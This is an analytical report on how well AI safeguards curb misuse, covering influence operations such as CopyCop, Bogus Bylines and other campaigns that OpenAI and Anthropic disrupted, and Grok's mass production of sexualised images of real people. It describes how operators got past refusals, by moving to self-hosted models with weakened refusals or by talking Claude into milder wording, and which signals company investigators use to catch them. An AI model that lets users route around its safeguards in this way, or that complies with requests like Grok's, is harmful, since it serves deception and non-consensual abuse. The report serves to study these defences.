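*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied 22,889 articles that one of the sites, DC Weekly, posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word from a few partisan outlets. After that, the wording was new, and one article included a line crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site also began to use mainstream American stories and Russian state media, since AI could translate an article and change its slant. In a survey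 experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones.

If the operators had lost all access to AI and gone back to copying, they would have published about 58% fewer articles a day, each about as persuasive as before. This is a rough upper limit on how much blocking AI could have reduced the site's output, assuming nothing else changed in September 2023.

In spring 2024 the network's sites began to have trouble reaching Western AI systems, according to the investigation in the Sun Journal, which draws on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service obtained. John Mark Dougan, an American former deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow and ran the sites, asked for money to build a server that could generate its own text. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, provided funding, and the server was running by that summer. The U.S.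 Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* (December 2024) adds that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow institute behind the operation, built the server to avoid foreign web hosts that would block it.

Western companies therefore made the network change tools, but neither report shows that it switched because a model refused its requests. It may have switched because it lost accounts or hosting.

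The switch did not shrink the network's audience. NewsGuard's estimate of its views rose from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million in October. If both figures are running totals since September 2023, average monthly views rose only from about 4.7 million to 5.3 million. The approaching presidential election could also explain that increase, so it is weak evidence that the new server made the propaganda more effective.

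Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network "very likely" runs altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. The security company's analysts found chatbot phrases that the operators had failed to delete from articles, including one that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. They also found a login page for privately run chatbots on a site linked to Dougan. Dougan had spoken publicly of using an uncensored Llama model, and a French television interview showed Dougan's screen displaying software for running models locally. The exact version is uncertain because models often misstate their knowledge cutoffs, but the evidence for a self-hosted model is strong.

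Investigators used other evidence to identify the sponsor. Recorded Future (2024) had traced part of the network's infrastructure to Russia. Dougan denied any link to Russian intelligence and told the Post that its documents must be fabricated. In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's own devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the data confirm the Moscow institute's funding. They also show that an associate sent Dougan proof of payments for the websites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier press reports had placed this associate in a GRU unit. The hack makes the attribution to Russia much harder to dispute, but those payments predate the AI server, so they don't help identify the model.

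CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, and DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) shows that it was still active this September. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, cites NewsGuard's count of 274 million views for 34 false claims about France and Germany. The self-hosted model probably contributed little to this reach. CopyCop uses it mainly to fill the sites with rewritten news so that they look real, while the invented stories rely on staged or faked videos and on influencers who share them. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future examined, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media.

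### Two other campaigns that carried on

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 automated accounts on X that replied to other users' posts, mostly in support of Republican candidates. In May 2024, one account posted that it was a model trained by OpenAI. From June, leaked text in the posts named an open-weight model with weakened refusals. The May post is less reliable evidence of which model the network used, because other developers' models sometimes make the same claim after training on text from OpenAI's models.

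Linvill and Warren do not know who ran the accounts or why they changed models, though they suspect a domestic campaign. The altered model still occasionally refused requests, and the accounts posted some of its refusals. The switch kept the campaign going, but more than 130,000 posts received only 5,584 likes and reposts in total, or about one for every 23 posts.

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes closer to showing directly what happens after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead with five of its six planned themes. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, apparently made without its models.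 In one meme, somebody had edited Takaichi into a photograph of a nationalist leader, which can be done without AI.

According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI thinks the operators probably used Chinese models on their own computers. The ChatGPT user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also wrote that 300 people worked on such operations in one province, so human staff may have done much of what ChatGPT declined to do.

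The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most-viewed meme OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which is a more likely explanation for the low reach than the refusal.

### The marginal-risk argument

Cases like these support a common argument against strict safeguards. It concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, and it has three premises:

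1. A blocked user can find another tool that will do the job.
2. The other tool works about as well.
3. The user will take the trouble to switch.

If all three are true, the deception happens anyway and the safeguard prevents very little.

There is strong evidence that other tools exist. People can download thousands of altered text models, and some image generators, such as StarryAI in 2024, block nothing. The market could change if the lax companies became stricter, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

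Whether the substitutes work as well depends on the task. CopyCop's Llama model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it can rewrite news articles in several languages. Recorded Future argues that removing refusals made the model worse at following instructions, which led to the leftover chatbot phrases that helped expose the network. That can be only part of the explanation, because careless operators leave such phrases with any model, as DC Weekly did when it used OpenAI's. A weaker model would probably be a greater handicap in tasks such as running a whole campaign without human help, where small errors add up over weeks.

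The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that users will bother to switch. CopyCop had a foreign intelligence service to pay for its server, and the operation against Takaichi had a large staff. Most people who ask for a fake photograph have neither, and many may act on impulse. The fake "California voter" picture spread as proof of fraud even though whoever made it had left Google's logo in the corner. Someone who doesn't take the time to crop out a logo may not install another model after a refusal.

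Running an altered model is also becoming easier for people with few technical skills. 10a Labs found 110 applications that connect such models to a messaging app, where people can use them as they would any chatbot. The effort of switching therefore deters casual users less than it did in 2024.

Switching takes time, even for well-funded operators. CopyCop needed several months to replace its access to Western AI, and a delay like that could matter if it came just before an election. Its server also required payments and a rented apartment, which gave investigators more to find. But an operator with a private model no longer sends its plans to an AI company. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back to ChatGPT for help with the paperwork.

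These cases can't show how often blocked users switch, because researchers noticed only campaigns that continued, and people who gave up after a refusal left nothing to find. Even the Takaichi case doesn't show whether the refusal caused the switch, since the operators may have planned to use other models from the start. To estimate d, researchers could record volunteers' browsing and compare those whom a chatbot refused with those whose similar requests it granted. The study would mostly capture casual users, who are missing from the known cases, but few people planning serious deception would volunteer.

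### When only some companies adopt a standard

A shared standard is much less effective while some companies stay outside it, because blocked users can switch to their services. In an invented example, 1,000 people who each want a fake picture are spread evenly over five AI services, and every service that adopts the standard blocks all of these people who use it. Half of the blocked users will go to another of the five services if one will help them. Another tenth will use an open-weight model or older tools regardless of what the companies do. The rest give up.

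| Services that adopt the standard | Users blocked | Blocked users who succeed elsewhere | Fakes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 200 | 120 | 80 (8%) |
| Four of five | 800 | 480 | 320 (32%) |
| All five | 1,000 | 100 | 900 (90%) |

The fifth company to join prevents more fakes than the first four together. Until it joins, everyone it would have blocked can still make a fake, and so can half of the people the other four turn away. In reality, some blocked users would not know which service still lacked the safeguard, so the fifth company's joining would have a smaller effect. But the example shows why a company that adopts a standard alone may see little benefit, and why a law that covers every service in a market can achieve more than a pledge that most of them sign.

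The 100 people who still succeed probably include the best-organised operators, so preventing 90% of the fakes might prevent much less than 90% of the harm. To reach those operators, a standard would also have to cover open-weight models, including those from China. By 10a Labs' count, 38% of the altered models and copies come from Chinese originals, and the Chinese share of new ones has been around half since mid-2025. Even a worldwide standard would apply only to future releases, and CopyCop already has a model good enough for its purposes.

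## Misuse that was detected after release

Because CopyCop used a private server, AI companies could not see its requests. Operators who use ChatGPT or Claude leave a record on the company's computers, and investigators can search it for patterns that no single request reveals.

### How investigators find an operation

A company can start an investigation when a classifier flags some requests, when several accounts behave alike, or when it receives a tip. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and the other two through tips, one from a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI.

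Investigators then read the account's conversations and look for public text that matches them. In one case, an account used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms around the world. The operator registered the sites from France within a ten-week period and ran them from one shared deployment, which let Anthropic tie them to a single account. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency, LKM Company.

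Once investigators understand an operation, the company bans its accounts and builds detectors for the same behaviour. It also shares indicators, such as website addresses and account names, so that other companies can recognise the operation on their own services.

A model's refusal depends mainly on the current conversation, while an investigator can also see volume, repetition and where the text ends up. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. In Kenya, an operator asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets about electricity prices, with instructions to make them look spontaneous.

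Operators also use chatbots for office work, which can reveal more about them than their propaganda does. The users of three Iranian state-aligned accounts hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and job titles. A Russian group that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A propaganda filter is unlikely to stop a progress report, but the report can show investigators what the group is doing and for whom.

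### Seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described Dark Clark and an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". The Iranian operators invented seven freelance journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles under their names. The articles were mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

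The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to assess the text against a publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT wrote a covering email to the editor. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) adds that the operators had it write a professional biography for one of the seven, "Michael Harrison". They also asked it for internal reports and batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

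A real freelancer could have made any of the requests about articles, and the articles did not have to be false. Mina points out that an article could make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy and mislead readers only about who was making it. A classifier designed to detect false claims might therefore not have blocked any of the articles.

Editors missed the deception too. One column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, did not check who Hoskins was because the column came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. PeaceVoice has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. That may not prevent a repeat, because a column written without AI under a false name would comply with such rules.

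Press coverage of OpenAI's report does not explain how the company first noticed the accounts, but some clues were available to outsiders. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign. Hoskins's social media profiles also showed activity from Iran. Either clue, or OpenAI's own monitoring, could have led the company to the operation.

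OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, about a year after the first article appeared. The latest article it found dates from October, so the bans did not stop publication immediately. The operators may have published drafts they had already finished or moved to another model, or an outlet may have reprinted an older piece.

The articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. Most followers of a news page never see a given post, and even fewer read the linked article, so the number of readers could be a small fraction of two million.

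The comments did much worse, usually drawing a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted views of the posts they had commented under, which made the campaign look far more successful than it was. OpenAI thinks the activity resembles that of a company running influence campaigns for hire, so the operators may have been trying to impress a customer.

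How much ChatGPT contributed is uncertain. OpenAI compares the seven journalists to "Alice Donovan", a reporter whom a Russian campaign invented in 2017, years before ChatGPT existed. Inventing a reporter doesn't require AI, though better English and pitches written for each outlet probably got more articles accepted.

### Grading an operation's impact

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It has six categories, based on how far content travels from the accounts that first posted it:

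- Category 1: The content stays on one platform, and few real people pick it up.
- Category 2: It appears on several platforms, but there is still no evidence that real people spread it widely.
- Category 3: It appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences.
- Category 4: It crosses from social media into other media, such as newspapers or radio.
- Category 5: Prominent people repeat it.
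- Category 6: It leads to a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence.

OpenAI graded the comments and articles from Bogus Bylines separately. It placed the comments in Category 2 because they appeared on several platforms but did not attract real users. It placed the articles in Category 4 because independent publications ran them. A higher grade would have required a well-known person to repeat the claims or a government to act on them, and the coverage describes neither.

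The scale ranks the route that content takes, which can be very different from the size of its audience. A single column in a small weekly can be enough for Category 4. Stop News, another operation that OpenAI disrupted, got about 255,000 views on YouTube, but OpenAI (2025) saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos or cited them in the media. OpenAI originally graded Stop News as Category 3 largely because of its apparent "information partnerships".

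A grade also covers the whole operation, including the parts that did not involve AI. Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category 5. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But they also ran a sham research centre in Latin America, and much of what it published was the research of local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The grade therefore doesn't measure how much less the operation would have achieved without ChatGPT.

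### Three other operations

Refusals played very different roles in three operations from 2026. Anthropic disrupted two of them, one run by a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic and the other by a Turkish technology company in Malaysia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the third, in which ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel.

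| Operation | What the model refused | What it produced | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus Bylines | Coverage mentions no refusals | Edited articles, pitches, comments, internal reports | Almost 100 articles published; Category 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Radio scripts, posts, briefings, staff contracts | Daily broadcasts on FM radio; Category 4 |
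| Malaysia | Several requests, some only in part | Voter-targeting system, software for about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news | No evidence of real engagement; Category 2 |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI mentions no refusals | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Few views for typical posts; low Category 3 |

In the Central African Republic, the operator wanted a story that named real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, so the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected someone from arrest or worse, even though the propaganda continued. Claude was less of an obstacle when the same operator had it score radio staff partly on their politics. Claude flagged the political criterion, but the operator kept it under a neutral name.

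The Malaysian case was similar. Claude identified one invented dossier as material for political defamation and refused some of the work, so the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the system. The platform combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them, and the fake accounts existed partly to inflate such figures.

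ChatGPT had only a minor part in the Burke Institute campaign. The operators used it mostly to write short posts promoting the campaign's website, and those posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation. The website published articles under the names of supposed experts. OpenAI checked 36 of these articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. Several Telegram channels linked to the campaign had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If ChatGPT had refused to write the posts, the operators could easily have written their own, and OpenAI might never have discovered the campaign. Refusals can therefore deprive investigators of information, though that is a poor reason to help with requests that would themselves do serious harm.

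None of these investigations measured whether anyone changed their mind or their vote, but the audiences they found were mostly small. *Cheap Tricks*, by the online network analysis company Graphika, also finds that some AI-enabled operations rely on masses of poor-quality content and get minimal visible engagement. This outside evidence makes it less likely that the AI companies are simply playing down the damage.

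### What a ban achieves

Banning an account interrupts an operation, but the operator can open another account or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes a ban on Iranian accounts that wrote articles and comments about the American and British elections. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the same group's return and calls it "recidivist". OpenAI (2025) reported that the group's new posts typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, and rated the operation Category 1, the lowest level of impact on the Breakout Scale.

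Operators also appear to use more than one company's models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed that year to an actor OpenAI banned in 2024. The actor seems to have switched to Anthropic's models after the ban, but may have used both companies' models from the start.

When AI companies share information, they can more easily detect operators who move from one service to another. OpenAI made the connection to Anthropic's case because Anthropic had published enough detail about it. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed a banned group returning to its service and told Anthropic, which then found the operation on Claude. Sharing cannot help when the operator moves to a private model.

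How quickly a developer stops misuse also matters. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's network before it could build a real audience, and the Category 2 grade supports this. But by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency's sites published those near-identical articles in September, and Anthropic's report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The agency therefore kept its access for at least eleven more weeks, which is long enough to cover most of an election campaign.

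### Why the reports cannot give a failure rate

These cases prove that people can get useful help with influence operations from models that have safeguards. They don't show how often the safeguards fail, because nobody knows how many operations got help or how many either sought it or were deterred from seeking it by the safeguards.

The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI uncovered 30 covert operations that used its models in two and a half years. If OpenAI caught 90% of such operations, the total would be about 33, but if it caught 10%, the total would be 300. The 30 cases also exclude people who gave up after a refusal or never tried because they expected one. Suppose 100 operations got help from the models. If the safeguards deterred another 100, they failed half the time, but if they deterred another 900, they failed a tenth of the time. OpenAI could have published the same 30 cases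 in either situation.

Counts of banned accounts have the same limitation. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or for similar work on attack tools. That percentage covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and malware may be easier to recognise than other misuse. A rise in bans next year could mean more attackers or better detection.

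The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical misuse. Selecting for novelty favours elaborate schemes over repetitive ones, which may be more common. A company's own interests may also influence the choice. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a Chinese campaign against American data centres that had no meaningful reach. The case may still deserve attention, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to publicise it, because a related network of accounts had spread false claims about the company.

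This selection makes trends hard to interpret. In May 2024, none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October 2026, OpenAI had reported one Category 4 operation and one Category 5 operation on the same day. Operators may have become more effective, but OpenAI may also have become better at finding sophisticated campaigns.

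Researchers could roughly estimate how many operations companies miss if two groups searched independently. Suppose a company finds 30 operations on its models, outside researchers find 20, and six appear on both lists. The company has found 30% of the researchers' cases. If it finds the same share of all operations, there are about 100 in total. In practice, both groups are likely to notice the clumsiest operators, and they exchange tips. Both increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Researchers could partly correct for the tips if every company disclosed how it found each operation, as Anthropic does for its nine, but they would also need a list of the cases that the company chose not to publish.

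## Sexual images made without consent

Making and posting a sexual image of a person without consent is harmful whether or not anyone believes the image is real, so researchers can estimate the damage partly by counting images. Even a complete list of influence operations would not show how much harm they did, because that depends on whether anyone believed the content.

Counts of these images are imperfect. An image seldom shows whether the person in it consented, and research groups define "sexualised" differently. Some images also do more harm than others, for example because more people see them or because the victim is a child. But a count of these images reflects harm much more closely than a count of fake ballot pictures would.

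### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The best-documented case involves xAI's chatbot Grok, which has a public account on X that users can tag in a reply to somebody else's post. According to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), this made abuse easier. Someone who wanted a sexual image of someone without their consent used to need a separate tool and then a place to post the result, but Grok made the image and published it in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to The Independent. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok carried out plain requests, so users did not have to get around any safeguard.

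Use of Grok rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared pictures that it had altered. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The New York Times reporters used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

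The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With help from AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This estimate is higher than the New York Times figure partly because it includes men and children. The center also found 101 sexualised images that likely showed children, which scales up to 23,338.

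The estimate is based on a count of only 101, so the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, and mistakes in judging age could add further error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. The center's definition of a sexualised image also includes swimwear, so it is probably broader than the legal definition of abuse material.

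The center's total of 3 million sexualized images could include pictures that people altered of themselves. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so the total does not measure how many images were made without consent.

### What X restricted

On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app remained free to use, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where the images are illegal, DW reports. Conger and colleagues found that these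 restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app or website.

X added both restrictions after the feature was in wide use, so neither was a pre-release safeguard. There is little sign that X prepared thoroughly before the launch. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok, and cites internal documents suggesting that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

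Blocking new images also doesn't remove those already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Measurements after the restrictions

AI Forensics came closest to a before-and-after comparison. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the first sample, 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. A Google model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions. In the sample, 53% showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

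The timing of this fall is puzzling, because X did not announce its block on altering photographs until the 14th. The subscription requirement came earlier, but by itself it should reduce the number of images without changing the sexualised share, unless subscribers request different kinds of images from other users. X may have turned on filters before announcing them, or users may already have been losing interest or becoming more cautious.

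Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged possible abuse, and one researcher checked every flagged case. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%, a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share falls to 2.94% if 57 cases in which users wrote as though they were the person shown are left out.

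| Measurement | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
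| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Fulfilled requests for intimate images of real people | About 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics figures in the table measure the same thing, so the table doesn't establish the steady decline it seems to show. Fontana and colleagues caution that they have no comparable data from before the restrictions and so cannot say whether abuse rose or fell. They also studied only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so their 3% doesn't account for refused requests and isn't a failure rate for the safeguards.

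There is better evidence of a lasting fall in overall image generation. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the messages mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In the February and March sample, Grok generated an image in 2.5% of conversations. The first figure is for requests and the second is for finished images, so refusals may explain some of the tenfold gap.

A few users were responsible for much of the remaining abuse. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, of whom 170 had more than one case and together accounted for 56.2% of the total. Even without a better filter, X could have prevented about 687 of the cases in the sample, or 45%, by barring each of those 170 users after their first case. This assumes they did not return under new accounts, which would have required another subscription.

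### How much of the fall the restrictions explain

Requests might have fallen in January even if X had done nothing, because novelty wears off and any count taken after a peak is likely to be lower. The threat of legal action also grew. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and a day later Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January.

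Still, the subscription requirement must have had some effect, because it cut off the people who had made most of the images. AI Forensics found that subscribers accounted for 22% of image generation before the change and virtually all of it afterwards. If subscribers had continued at the peak rate and everybody else had stopped, Grok's output would have fallen from about 490,000 images a day to 108,000, still three times the level before the surge. This estimate assumes that the 22% share applied during the peak, but it suggests that a payment barrier could remove most of the volume without returning it to normal.

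Grok's private chatbot is a useful comparison because xAI ran it during the same weeks and under the same publicity. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) between 14 and 16 January and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, a drop that could be due to chance.

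Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images on the earlier scale. xAI had not made Grok refuse to produce such images in general, so specific limits on the public account are the most likely reason for the change. This is good evidence that the restrictions changed the public account's output, but weaker evidence about the total amount of abuse, because users could move to the private chatbot and nobody has published counts of its output before and after the restrictions. Even if users did move, some harm may have fallen, since a private image does not automatically appear under the victim's post.

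Legal pressure may also explain where X applied the limits. According to AI Forensics, the Digital Services Act covers Grok on X but, as of January, did not cover Grok's website and apps. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, similarly decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom also announced its own audit of Grok on X, but *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) gives no results from it. As of its October update, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's case was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

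### Other chatbots and smaller sites

Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Reuters did not report how many prompts each received. If each chatbot received only 20 and declined them all, its true failure rate would be unlikely to exceed 14%, far below Grok's 67% to 82%. These companies were clearly able to build chatbots that refuse such requests.

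But the Reuters reporters made refusal easy by stating that the subjects did not consent. A real abuser can leave that out or claim to be the person in the photograph. Fontana and colleagues found that many abusive requests asked for a series of small changes that might each look harmless alone. They recommend that safeguards examine the whole conversation and the pictures together. The Reuters test does not show how well the three rivals do this.

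ChatGPT and Gemini did not produce a similar public flood of images, but this does not prove that their refusals prevented one. Those chatbots usually answer in private, so outsiders could not have counted the images the same way. Grok's public replies also showed other users what the tool would do, which may have increased demand.

People refused by a major chatbot may also turn to specialised websites or open-weight tools. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. The others appeared, for example, on pages promoting AI tools or in leftover search results.

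Shultz and colleagues searched sites already known for such material, so their results cannot show what share of the abuse happens elsewhere. Conger and colleagues' figures suggest that a mainstream product can add a great deal. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest specialised forums, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The totals aren't directly comparable, because a video may do more harm than a single image and stay online for years. But many Grok users had probably never sought out a specialised site.

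### The child-safety pledges and the rising counts

In April 2024, Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology group, announced a joint pledge by AI companies. Signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, evaluate models for child safety before release, and continue to respond to risks afterwards. The promise about training data resembles the filter Stability had already applied to Stable Diffusion's training data.

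The signatories also agreed to publish progress reports. These reports are evidence only that the signatories adopted the measures, and any count of blocked requests in them would have the same gaps as OpenAI's total of 250,000 rejected requests for pictures of politicians.

xAI was not among the original signatories, so the Grok episode does not test this pledge. It is more relevant to a different promise. AI Forensics notes that xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which asks companies to consider risks from child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. That commitment did not keep Grok from producing them on a huge scale.

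The longest series of counts comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The growth rates can differ because one report may contain a single image or a large collection.

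As the total rose 14%, the material also shifted from still images toward video. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reports that 3,443 of the 8,029 items found in 2025 were videos, an increase of 26,385%. If both percentages start from the same 2024 data, the charity found about 13 videos and 7,000 still images that year. The number of still images then fell by about a third in 2025, to 4,586, while videos rose to more than 40% of the total. Better video generators probably explain much of this change, though a few prolific creators could also have affected it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that some people make large sets showing the same child.

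In the first six months of 2026, British children filed 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may involve ordinary editing instead of AI, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

These increases do not show that the 2024 pledge failed. Image and video generators improved and gained many users over the same period. If the number of users doubled and the pledge cut abuse per user by 40%, total abuse would still rise by 20%. Some abusers also use open-weight models that developers released before the pledge, or tools from companies that never signed it.

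Changes in detection could also have pushed the count up or down. The charity began monitoring AI material only in early 2023, and analysts and the public may have become better at finding it. But analysts partly rely on visible mistakes to recognise an AI-made image, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), and such mistakes are becoming rarer. A falling total would therefore not have proved that the pledge worked. To judge the pledge, researchers would need to know which tools produced the images and whether the share from signatories' products had fallen.

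### Why the result may not apply to election fakes

The Grok episode supports the view that safeguards on a widely used product have the most effect on casual users. Grok produced millions of sexualised images when the tool was free, public and allowed such requests, and far fewer people seem to have used it once they had to pay. Each sexual image harms the person in it, so stopping many casual users prevents a lot of harm. Stopping them may matter much less in an election, where a few well-organised operators could do most of the damage.

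A sexualised edit of a real person's photograph is also easier to recognise than a political lie. The system has the original photograph and the requested change, and it can refuse by default because few legitimate users need such an edit. Refusing every picture of ballot fraud would also block honest illustrations.

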